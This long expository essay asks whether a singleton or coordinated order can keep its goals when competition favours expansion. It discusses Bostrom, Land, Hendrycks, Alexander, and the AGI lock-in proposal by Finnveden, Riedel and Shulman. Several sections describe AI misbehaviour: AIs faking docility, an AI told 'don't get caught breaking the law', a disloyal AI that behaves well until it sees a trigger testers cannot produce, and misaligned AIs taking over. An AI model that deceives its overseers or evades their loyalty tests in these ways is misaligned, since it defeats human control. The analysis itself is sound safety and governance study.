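# Can a single dominant power or a coordinated order keep its goals when competition favours expansion?

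## The argument from selection and the conditions it needs

Selection on goals happens when agents with some goals survive, grow or copy themselves more than agents with other goals, which changes the mix of goals in the population. The agents may be states, firms, artificial intelligences or space colonies, and the mix can change even if no agent changes its own goals. An agent that reinvests everything will tend to outgrow one that spends part of its income on art, justice or the comfort of its members, and given enough time, the reinvesting agents will own nearly everything.

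The British philosopher Nick Land, the best-known theorist of accelerationism (roughly, the view that nobody can or should hold back technological and economic competition), expects this fate for every goal except the pursuit of intelligence. One reply is that this fate requires a multipolar world, one with several independent powers, none able to control the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that controlling evolution would require a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-making power at its highest level. A coordinated order, in which several powers bind themselves by rules they can monitor and enforce, might also be enough. Whether either could keep its goals, and what it would have to give up to do so, depends on the selection argument's assumptions.

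### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means, as a sailor may want money to buy a boat. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used this distinction to state the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a brilliant machine could without contradiction have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed some exceptions, such as a mind that strongly wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long. He added in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility. How hard a given combination would be to build, and how common it would become once many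 such agents had to compete, are separate questions.

Bostrom also gave a reason to expect goals to last. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so almost any agent has an instrumental reason to protect them from alteration, which he called goal-content integrity. A defender of the selection argument can accept this, because even if every agent kept its goals perfectly, those whose goals slowed their expansion would still make up a shrinking share of the total.

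The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives a recent version of the argument. It concedes that a genius paperclip maximiser, an agent whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, is a logically possible mind, and calls this logical orthogonality. It rejects empirical orthogonality, its term for the expectation that such arbitrary goals would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. It claims that goals that involve intelligence and keeping options open have "a systematic Darwinian advantage". Land's own target was broader. In a passage quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he opposed the whole idea that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence".

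The simplest form of the argument does not depend on intelligence. A pure expander is an agent whose only final goal is to grow and take resources as fast as possible. Pure expanders outgrow all other agents, so eventually only pure expanders remain.

### Four conditions and four escapes

The four conditions below are this report's way of organising a scattered debate, in which people who all say that goals can survive competition often deny different conditions. No single author sets out the argument this way.

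1. There are several competitors. An agent without rivals has nobody to lose ground to. A singleton escapes here, and so does a coordinated order if its enforcement is complete.
2. Goals vary, and successors inherit them. If all agents want the same thing, no goal can gain on another, and if successors want something unrelated to what their predecessors wanted, no gain lasts. The escape is error correction, which means copying goals so exactly that no expansionist variant ever appears.
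3. Goals make a difference to growth. An agent with some quite different final goal can still copy the strategy of its fastest rival, expand now and enjoy the proceeds later. If the copy is good enough, its goal costs it nothing.
4. There is enough time. Small differences in growth take ages to add up. With a finite frontier, the race may end before they do: once somebody has claimed everything, and nobody can take a neighbour's holdings, the shares stay where they are.

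Error correction keeps new goals from appearing within a lineage, but it does not prevent selection between lineages that already have different goals. Selection between two such lineages is most effective when both copy their goals perfectly, because neither drifts towards the other. An agent that relies on exact copying therefore also needs to have no faster-growing rival, or to match the growth of the one it has.

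### The arithmetic

Take two lineages, a lineage being an agent together with the copies and successors that share its goal. The faster one, A, grows at a rate *g*. The slower one, B, grows at *g* − *c*, where *c* is its goal-preservation cost, here the growth it gives up in order to keep its final goal unchanged. After *t* years the odds of B against A are

B(t) / A(t) = (B₀ / A₀) × exp(−*ct*)

The common rate *g* has dropped out, so the result does not depend on how fast the whole economy grows. If two lineages start at the same size and their growth rates differ by 0.1 percentage points a year, the slower one is about 0.37 times the size of the faster one after 1,000 years and holds 27 per cent of the total. After 10,000 years it is about 1/22,000 the size. Even if the slower lineage, B, starts a million times larger than A, A still draws level after about 13,800 years.

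These figures are shares, and a lineage can lose share while growing much richer. If A grows at 1 per cent a year, then over the first 1,000 years A grows about 22,000-fold and B about 8,100-fold. The conclusion that only pure expanders remain follows only if the expanders will at some point want what B holds and be able to take it.

If B has no rival, the same handicap still leaves it with about 37 per cent of what it could otherwise have had after 1,000 years. But its share of the world's resources is 100 per cent throughout. The 37 per cent figure is the same as before, but it now compares B with a hypothetical version of itself, which cannot crowd anybody out.

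If *s* is the slower lineage's share of the total, it changes at the rate −*c* × *s*(1 − *s*). The rate is zero when one lineage holds everything (*s* = 1) or when B has copied A's strategy so well that *c* is zero. The share also stops changing when the frontier closes. If expansion ends after 500 years, the odds in the example stay at about 0.61 and B keeps 38 per cent. The formula has no term for inheritance because it assumes that each lineage keeps its goal for the whole of *t*.

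The formula also takes for granted that *c* stays constant, and I see no reason in the mathematics why it should.

The outcome depends on the total disadvantage B accumulates over time by keeping its goal. If B learns to keep its goal with less disadvantage, so that the gap halves every 1,000 years, the odds never fall below about 0.24, however long the race lasts. The selection argument therefore requires a disadvantage that persists.

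### How faithful the copying has to be

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) responded to Perry Metzger's claim that limited resources and competing actors who can pass on their characteristics are enough for selection pressure. Yudkowsky asked how much pressure these conditions produce. He used Price's equation, which in its simplest form equates the change in a trait's average with the covariance between that trait and relative fitness. The rate −*c* × *s*(1 − *s*) is that covariance for two lineages. The average changes little if the trait varies little or has little connection to reproduction.

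Corporations compete, die and occasionally spin off new companies, but much of a corporation's character comes from its key officers, and a chief executive cannot be copied into a spin-off. If great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, the effects of selection more than four generations back have been lost. DNA is copied with around one error in a hundred million bases per generation. This accuracy lets a gene with a 3 per cent advantage spread over 768 generations and remain intact when a second gene that depends on it arises. Even so, such a gene has only about a 6 per cent chance of taking over, because most are lost by chance while they are still rare.

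Yudkowsky's example of self-copying nanodevices is close to using error correction to escape selection. If the builders encrypt the replication instructions so that a single flipped bit scrambles the whole decrypted text, a mistake made during assembly ends with the device that carries it, because its grandchildren get a clean copy of the original. He added that such devices would pass through few generations before they ran out of atoms, and that selection needs a large part of the population to die repeatedly to free up resources. Devices that consumed the Earth might complete less than one further generation before the Sun died.

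Yudkowsky's requirements are for building complex adaptations, and the selection argument needs less. A commenter under his post gave the example of a nanobot with a built-in brake on replication. One mutation breaks the brake and the offspring multiply without limit, so a single step of selection is enough. Space colonisers who were rare at the start could come to dominate the frontier in the same way. Yudkowsky's requirements are therefore a strong objection to the idea that competition by itself will create elaborate new drives, but a much weaker one to the idea that it will select among agents who already differ. Even this selection requires agents to pass on their goals with some fidelity, and that includes pure expanders, who lose their advantage if their descendants develop other interests, such as art.

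### Do AI systems meet the conditions?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks that AIs meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and different variants propagate at different rates. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he expects many AIs rather than one, because capable systems will spread gradually and because firms, armies and private users will want them for different jobs. Later AIs resemble earlier ones because developers reuse architectures, data and training environments even when they train a model from scratch. Some variants spread faster than others because customers and competitors copy whatever works.

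He argues that this selection is already under way among corporations and militaries. He imagines companies that constrain their AIs with rules such as "don't break the law", and a less scrupulous company that tells its AI "don't get caught breaking the law" instead. The second AI may rarely break the law, but it has more options, so it does better when breaking the law helps. He calls traits "selfish" if they spread an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, counts as selfish even an AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors, because humans end up with less control.

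One of Hendrycks's examples, Internet Explorer, supports more than one conclusion. Microsoft used its monopoly to push the browser on users, but they deserted it, and the company issued the final version in 2022. Market dominance did not save the product, so a monopoly should not be confused with a singleton. But Microsoft is still in the browser business because it copied its rival Google. Its newer browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

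In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's definition but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Lewontin's conditions are a bare minimum and don't specify who or what does the selecting. Blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but breeders with foresight have produced meek, obedient dogs by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing. The usual test of domestication is control over reproduction, and people decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. In their example, GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Developers also borrow from one another so freely that AI lineages mix, which weakens selection between them.

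They do not equate "domesticated" with "safe", since an army that selects the most lethal system is also domesticating it. They also consider an AI clever enough to work out what its breeders want and fake docility. They answer that an AI with a motive to fake must already be selfish, so faking cannot explain how selfishness arose. For a Darwinian explanation, the trait would have to build up over many generations without the designers responding. This is a fair answer about the origin of selfishness, but it is less reassuring if the motive arises in some other way, as they acknowledge.

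The harder problem for Boudry and Friederich is that the breeders compete. They point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive industries. In *The Selfish Machine*, a popular summary of the paper, Boudry (2025) adds that even hostile nations have no use for AIs that turn on their makers. But airlines compete under national and international regulators, as the paper says, so their record is evidence about competition inside a partly coordinated order. Hendrycks worries about what happens without one, when each firm drops a little oversight because checking is slow and its rivals have stopped doing it, even though no firm wants a selfish machine. Domestication changes which traits win, but which traits the breeders can reward without falling behind depends on how hard their rivals press them.

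Boudry and Friederich accept that if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection could produce the drives for dominance and self-preservation that Hendrycks fears. Boudry, writing in February 2025, saw no sign that this would happen soon. He and Friederich also doubt that AIs far more intelligent than humans would submit to blind evolution when they could plan their own development. That doubt may be justified, and a lineage that plans its own changes may well keep its goals through them, but such planning does not stop a neighbour from growing faster. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle and thwart natural selection altogether.

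## Bostrom's singleton: one power that sets the terms of competition

Nearly twenty years before Hendrycks, Bostrom argued that only worldwide coordination could stop such a struggle. *The Future of Human Evolution*, first written in 2004, argues against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing better things because it has done so until now. Bostrom thought this record was weak evidence, partly because observers exist only where life has lasted. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, every observer would live on one of the others, with a long history of success behind it. Without predicting a bad outcome, he described two ways in which competition could keep producing complexity and intelligence while removing everything that makes life valuable, and asked what could be done if events were heading that way.

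### Outsourced minds and endless work

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploading, scanning a brain in fine detail and running it as a computer program. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to split minds into modules, and a market in modules develops. An upload that rents arithmetic from a specialist firm gets more done than one that does its own, and the same becomes true of language and eventually of decisions about how to live. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are outcompeted. If the winning combinations of modules are not conscious, the result is a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings to benefit from it. Bostrom allowed that modules might work well only in bundles about the size of a human mind, but he saw no reason to count on it.

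In the second scenario the workers stay conscious, but love, jokes, sport and philosophy no longer improve their fitness. The fittest workers are those who do "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom explained why the leisure people have today gives little reassurance about the future. Human desires took shape in conditions that no longer hold. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly any man does. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, averaged nine children per woman, which suggests how quickly a culture that favours large families can grow. Uploaded minds could copy themselves almost at once, doubling their population in days or less. No economy could keep up, because even if colonists spread in all directions at the speed of light,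 their resources would grow only as a power of time, while the population grew exponentially. Average income would fall towards subsistence, leaving nothing for hobbies.

Bostrom doubted that art and play would survive as displays that only the fit can keep up, like the peacock's tail. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would certify its abilities more efficiently than a poem could. Many displays also have no value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

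### Why one group's restraint fails

Bostrom used "eudaemonic" for agents who keep their consciousness and spend part of their resources on activities they enjoy for their own sake. He contrasted them with fitness-maximisers, who put everything into growth. The fitness-maximisers might seize the eudaemonic agents' property, or they might leave it alone and come to own nearly everything else. He considered even the milder outcome a disaster, because matter and sunlight that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to agents who would not use them that way.

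Bostrom considered two remedies. The first is to stop fitness-maximisers from arising. Exact copying can prevent random mutations, but uploads would also learn, install new abilities and swap modules, and nobody could foresee all the effects without freezing society in place. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread. That leaves the second remedy, changing which traits help agents spread. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole minds. Bostrom preferred this to a ban because it would let outsourcing continue wherever it was most productive. The government would not have to suppress every agent without an inner life. Property-owning robots that feel nothing might add to everyone else's wealth, and only those that threatened to crowd out eudaemonic agents would need restraining.

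A free-marketeer could reply that people who value art can already spend their own money on it. Bostrom had three answers. Powerful fitness-maximisers might rob the others, openly or by lobbying for unfair laws. The children of art lovers might not love art. And the survival of eudaemonic life into the far future is a public good, so each person who wants it has a reason to let others pay for it.

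Suppose a single country adopts the tax. The policy works within its borders, but "evolutionary selection would simply reemerge at a higher level", because neighbours without the tax grow faster. If restraint lowers a country's growth rate by a tenth, and economies double every twenty years, the country halves in size relative to an unrestrained rival every 200 years. If uploads let economies double every month, its relative size halves every ten months. Faster growth brings the loss forward because restraint removes a fraction of growth instead of a fixed number of percentage points. Governments that could see this coming might drop the policy long before anyone overtook them. Bostrom concluded from this that only a singleton could control evolution.

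How much the word "only" rules out depends on what Bostrom counts as a singleton. He also imagined a general war for resources in which eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximisers fought on both sides. If agents could prove, perhaps by mind-scanning, that they had permanently bound themselves to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents could bargain for a place in the winning coalition and be safe afterwards. He classed that coalition as a kind of singleton. Nearly any arrangement that permanently ends the competition fits such a broad definition, which makes his conclusion easier to accept but less informative.

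Bostrom's case for a singleton still has gaps. In a footnote, he granted that strictly enforced property rights might limit the damage to resources that the eudaemonic agents did not already own. If they had claimed a large share before the frontier closed, they could then keep it without a singleton. He also assumed that restraint lowers productivity. In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats it as an open empirical question how uncompetitive the various kinds of goodness are, even in the limit.

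### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Bostrom wrote that the agency at the top would be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and would have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

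A government of the whole Earth would fail this test if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. The colonies could outgrow it, and its taxes would handicap it just as taxes handicap a single country. Distance matters only because it limits contact, so the universe could hold many singletons if none could ever affect another.

The definition allows many forms of rule. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or one person who had been uploaded and then enhanced until nobody could resist. A singleton doesn't need a central office either. Bostrom would count all advanced cultures together as one agency if they came to hold the same basic values, and he said the same of a universal moral code whose followers favoured one another. All of these can solve coordination problems on a world scale, such as arms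 races or a rush to grab the resources of space.

Bostrom's machine singleton could govern evolution without running everyone's life. It might be almost undetectable in daily business, guaranteeing security, enforcing a few rules and leaving its inhabitants to pursue their own goals, much as a liberal state does. Its rules would determine which competitive strategies succeeded. It could use separate tax codes to favour conscious minds over unconscious ones, and ban the most dangerous types. Firms and cultures would go on competing under those rules. The singleton could even set up new evolutionary processes to increase diversity, and intervene later if one turned out badly. These measures might slow growth considerably, but there would be no outside rival growing faster.

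Agents inside the singleton that profit from growth still have a reason to want the tax repealed, and the richer they become, the more able they are to get it repealed. Bostrom therefore required a singleton to regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal development could overturn its constitution. He thought that surveillance and control over motivation might make a singleton permanently stable, but this is a claim about technology that does not follow from the definition alone.

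### Alexander's gardener

Ten years after Bostrom's paper, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the argument its most famous image in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for competition that pushes everyone into doing what nobody wants. He had been reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* alongside an essay by Land about "Gnon", a name for the laws of nature treated as a god who punishes societies that defy him.

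One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so together they wipe out all the profit. If every farm runs a filter that costs $300 a month, the pollution stops and each farm earns $700. Then one farmer, Steve, switches his filter off. He now earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they start to copy him. By the time 400 farms have stopped filtering, Steve earns $600, less than when everybody filtered, and those who still filter earn $300. The farmers could sign a pact, but each would earn more if all the others signed and he did not.

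A reply on the blog Nintil calls Alexander too pessimistic and suggests that his conclusion is weaker if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of wholly so. That would not be enough by itself in the lake example. A farmer who valued each dollar of a neighbour's profit at five cents would think the filter worth about $51 a month, and he would have to value that dollar at about thirty cents before he willingly paid $300. A little unselfishness achieves more when people use it to enforce a rule. A fine of $300 a month makes the filter worth running even for a completely selfish farmer, so the farmers need only enough public spirit to collect the fine. But farmers who reliably collect fines already form a small coordinated order, which is what Alexander wanted on a larger scale.

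Land advised complying with Gnon. Other writers in his circle hoped that a closed authoritarian society could keep destructive competition out. Alexander answered that foreign civilisations without its restrictions would probably outcompete it, which is Bostrom's point about the local power. His own solution, which Carlsmith quotes, was to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He acknowledged that perfect coordination by somebody with a god's-eye view also carries the risk of a Stalin, and he called the choice between that and endless traps a really hard problem. Carlsmith thinks that Alexander had nonetheless chosen the gardener by the end of the essay.

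Carlsmith also observes that Land took Moloch's side, and that enthusiasts for Land's ideas tend to confuse the claim that the strong will bring about good things with the claim that whatever the strong bring about is good. A gardener is an answer to Land's prediction, but not to someone who holds that strength is good wherever it leads, because that person will not care about the garden. Carlsmith answers that person with the example of self-replicating grey goo that eats your mother.

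An accelerationist has a better objection, which is that a would-be gardener must first outrun its rivals. It would do so under the pressure that Alexander describes, giving up scruples for power, and by the time it wins it may no longer want a garden. This risk grows with the length of the race. An agent that gives up a tenth of its growth rate falls behind an unrestrained rival by a factor of two over ten of the rival's doublings, which a modest head start would offset. Over a hundred doublings, it falls behind by a factor of about a thousand. So a singleton that forms early could keep goals that it would have lost in a long contest. A contender might also keep its goal by racing as hard as everyone else and acting on the goal only after victory, though it would have to resist any change to that goal along the way.

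### When the gardener is bad

A singleton that can keep its goals may have bad ones. This was Bostrom's main worry about a singleton, because a whole civilisation would then go bad at once. Today, if a country adopts a ruinous economic system, its neighbours may overtake or invade it. Its people can also emigrate, foreign inventions can reach it, and the example of a happier society next door can inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom pointed out that a bad singleton would face none of these checks.

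Several of those checks are themselves forms of competition between states. A singleton that protects its goals from selection protects cruel or foolish goals as well as good ones. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* describes a similar trade-off, in which such an order would end arms races but remove any choice between systems of rule. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within its borders, so that some comparison and experiment survived. This precaution is sensible but depends on the ruler's goodwill, because a bad singleton would have every reason to shut down a society that exposed its failings.

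Bostrom also listed more ordinary drawbacks. Some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy, whose expense might exceed the gains from coordination. Building a singleton by force while other powers could still fight back might be catastrophic, and trying to prevent one might also be catastrophic in some circumstances. In the 2004 paper, he had separated the claim that a singleton may be the only remedy from the question of what anyone should do now, because steps towards one could also make a permanent global tyranny more likely.

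### Would one form?

In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating life would eventually form a singleton. His first reason was the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and regional alliances, which would end in a single world order if it continued. He also expected better surveillance, lie detection and artificial intelligence to make central control easier, although cryptography might make some kinds harder. A catastrophe could create the political will for one, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. Or one agency might get so far ahead in AI or molecular nanotechnology that it could stop everyone else from catching up.

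The historical trend toward larger political units suggests that a singleton may form, but the last step, to a world order, differs from the earlier ones. City-states merged partly because they had outside enemies, and a world order would have none. The League of Nations and the United Nations also left their members in command of their own armies. The argument that one power could gain a decisive lead relies less on history, and most recent work on the question addresses that argument.

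A lead large enough to let one power dominate is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that, past some point, a leader in AI could maintain its lead indefinitely or even widen it. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who finds it plausible that a lead of a few months could be enough, because in a rapid intelligence explosion that might be the gap between roughly human-level systems and vastly superhuman ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the underlying premise, which it calls the "Durable Lead Assumption". It finds this premise in American policy, including an executive order that promises to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

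*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) stresses that advantage is relative and that nuclear weapons set a high bar for a decisive lead, since superintelligence would have to undermine a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation credibly. If AI spread through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state might not gain military dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose. Being one rung ahead on a ladder of AI capability may achieve little, it argues, and dominance may require something like being at level 30 while competitors are at level 15. The paper also cites work by Ding and Dafoe, who concluded from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI progress was rather unlikely to turn quickly into military supremacy.

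A single power could also gain control without force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that AIs able to replace human workers could give their developer a large economic advantage, which it might turn into stable control without building more capable AI. Mass persuasion is another possible route. But the paper also warns that advanced AI systems will probably have their own goals, in which case a country could win the race and have its AI's goals persist instead of its own.

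### A close race

So far no AI developer has pulled far ahead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. The data for this count run to June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It scores 161.0 against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

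The count is of models, so it overstates how often one company displaced another. OpenAI frequently replaced itself, as when GPT-5 Pro edged past GPT-5 in October 2025. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. The gap between countries is more relevant to whether one state could dominate. Epoch AI puts China's average lag behind the American frontier at seven months, with a range of four to 14. A later comparison shows a similar gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scores about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier.

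A lead of a fixed number of months can matter more as progress speeds up. Suppose that some militarily useful ability doubles every seven months and a follower is seven months behind. The leader then has twice the follower's ability. If AI starts to do most AI research and the ability doubles every month, the same lead becomes a factor of 128, and a lead of seven weeks would be a factor of about three. This is the serious version of Aschenbrenner's argument, and a long record of narrow leads at the slower pace does not refute it. The index also measures only performance on tests. It leaves out how many copies of a model a country can run, what weapons it can build with them, and whether a developer is keeping something stronger for its own use.

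The follower also has some advantages. It can copy published methods and steal unpublished ones. *Against racing to AGI* refers to a five-level security scale on which only developers at the highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A follower with nuclear weapons that saw a rival approaching a decisive lead could threaten to act before the rival achieved it. A singleton also does not require one power to win, because Bostrom counted a stable alliance of leading powers as one. Evenly matched powers, each unsure of coming first and afraid of coming second, have more reason to negotiate than a power that expects to win.

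## An AI institution built to keep its goals for millions of years

Bostrom thought that surveillance and control over motivation might make a singleton permanently stable, but he did not work out how. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed design in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They use "lock-in" to mean the point at which powerful actors have become very unlikely to adopt values outside some narrow range.

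They claim only that this is feasible. They think one could reasonably argue that Darwinian pressure will probably push life towards maximal reproductive fitness instead, so a follower of Land could accept their argument and still expect competition to win.

They also make two large assumptions. One is that developers have solved the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The other is that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. The argument therefore starts after the institution has escaped outside competition, and the remaining question is whether its goals would survive from then on. Riedel's earlier review, *Value lock-in notes* (2021), took AGI with stable goals as its starting point, while the joint paper tries to show how an institution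 could keep those goals stable.

### Storing a goal

A written text preserves a goal badly, because it does not settle questions that its author did not foresee. Nobody can now find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies raise. Finnveden and colleagues consider storing minds instead. If engineers can scan and run a human brain, the institution could store copies of its founders' minds and consult them. Otherwise, an AI could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length and keep enough data about them to predict their views on new ones. The goal might be to make decisions democratically, to ban certain weapons or to revere a particular religion. A few goals could not be preserved this way, such as one that condemns lock-in itself.

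A computer can check digital data against spare copies and repair any differences. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data (about eight quadrillion bits) for a billion years with less than a 1 per cent chance of any error.

Finnveden started from an error rate of about 1.5 errors a day for every 100 billion bits of ordinary computer memory. At that rate, an unprotected bit has a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving a billion years. If the computer stores three copies of each bit and resets them to their majority value once a day, almost all the bits in a petabyte survive, but a million or more go wrong. With five copies of each bit, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving. To protect against earthquakes and careless deletions, Finnveden added five sites in different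 parts of the world. Even if each site had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, and staff took a day to replace it, the chance of never losing all five at once in a billion years would be about 99.96 per cent. Keeping five copies at each of five sites requires 25 times the original storage.

The institution also has to protect its calculations from errors, which it can do by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common result. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion-step calculation needs about twice as many as a million-step one.

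Trammell then asked whether a civilisation that gave 96 per cent of its storage to spare copies would lose out to competitors. Finnveden agreed that it would suffer if it treated all its data this way, but said that protecting the minds of a few decision-makers would take few resources. He added that random errors might tend to split a civilisation into squabbling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer. In that case, even a rival with no interest in preserving its values would need error correction, so using it would put neither side at a disadvantage.

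### Keeping the agents faithful

A perfect record of a goal does not make anyone act on it. Human institutions have to delegate to people who also want status, sex and a long life. In Finnveden and colleagues' proposal, AIs that share the institution's goal would do every task its survival depends on. These AIs could make mistakes, but they would never deliberately undermine the institution.

Nobody yet knows how to build AGI to this standard. The authors think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's developers do. The institution would need only human-level AI, and it could ban unaligned competitors so that its own systems would not have to compete with them. Its engineers could also spend years studying how one system thinks before relying on it. If people build powerful AI without solving alignment, the authors expect misaligned AIs to eventually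 rule the world.

Even an AI that starts out faithful may undergo value drift, an unintended change in its goals over time. If an AI kept its values in a separate file that learning didn't change, the institution could protect that file. But human values seem to be spread across many habits of thought and intuitions, and an AI built the same way might change its goals as it learned. Most of the paper's precautions address this harder case.

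The institution would often return AIs doing routine work to a tested state, so that drift had little time to build up. Some jobs need long experience, so a research engineer, for example, would work under copies of itself that had spent much less time on the subject and had to approve each new design. In an unforeseen case, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it the relevant facts and ask for a ruling. The way the facts are presented can sway the ruling, so for important decisions the institution would brief several copies differently, vary the order of the arguments and have the copies debate the result.

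The institution would also test loyalty by placing AIs in simulated crises and giving them chances to betray it. If the testers are as capable as the AI they are testing, they should notice any clue that would reveal the simulation. But they cannot simulate every situation. Multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy, but finding the primes from their product can be impossible in practice. A disloyal AI could therefore behave well until somebody showed it the factors of a particular number, which it could check instantly but no tester could produce. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an AI whenever it meets such an input, and inspecting its internal computations for signs that it is waiting for one.

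Voting protects against random drift at little expense. Suppose that five copies judge a question and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are, and there are ways to choose three copies out of five in ten different combinations, so

P(majority wrong) ≈ 10 × (1/1,000)³ = 1/100,000,000

If one error in every hundred comes from a flaw that all the copies share, they will all go wrong together about once in 100,000 questions. That is a thousand times as often as the formula predicts, and a panel of 5,000 copies would do no better than a panel of five. The paper recommends majority votes only for drift that is effectively random, and suggests giving the voters slightly different backgrounds. But the voters would still come from one design and share its flaws.

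Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour a central body to interpret a complicated goal. The other AIs would need only to understand its rulings roughly, to want to follow them and to ask when in doubt. This would keep distant parts of the institution from developing different versions of the goal and fighting over them. But any mistake at the centre would spread to everyone, so they suggest having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

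### Disasters and rivals

The institution could keep spare copies of its data, AIs and equipment all over the Earth, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy it. For a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years, with a constant yearly risk of failure *r*, it needs

(1 − *r*)^1,000,000 = 0.99, so *r* ≈ 1/100,000,000

A yearly risk of one in a million would reduce the institution's chance of lasting a million years to 37 per cent. Humanity already faces about the same yearly risk from nature. The paper cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural disasters will cause human extinction or a collapse without recovery this century.

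An institution run by machines should do better. It would not catch biological diseases. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people everywhere mainly because their dust can block sunlight for years and kill crops. Machines, however, could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. Asteroids much larger than the one that killed the dinosaurs are much rarer. For these reasons, Finnveden and colleagues expect that such a civilisation could survive natural disasters for at least millions of years.

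The limit of one in 100 million applies to all causes of failure combined, including bad votes. If a wrong majority would change the goal permanently, a single five-copy vote each year uses up the whole limit. With a vote every day, the chance of lasting a million years falls below 3 per cent. Adding two more copies to the panel raises it to nearly 99 per cent. Errors shared by all the copies are far more dangerous. If all the copies go wrong together once in 100,000 votes, even one vote a year leaves the institution with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

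The risk need not stay constant. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades and then improve. If it halved its yearly risk every century, it could start at about 1 in 14,000 and still have a 99 per cent chance of lasting as long as the halving continued. Half of the total risk would fall in the first century.

To deal with human and AI opponents, a dominant institution could build loyal AIs that far outnumbered potential rebels. At the extreme, it could assign an AI to watch each person. The paper gives a 2022 price of about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. Watching one person would then cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion, around seven times what the world economy produced in 2022. But the price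 of computation has fallen between six-fold and 300-fold per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the total to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion, and AGI might make the economy much larger. The paper therefore concludes that even total surveillance would probably take only a small fraction of what a society with AGI could produce.

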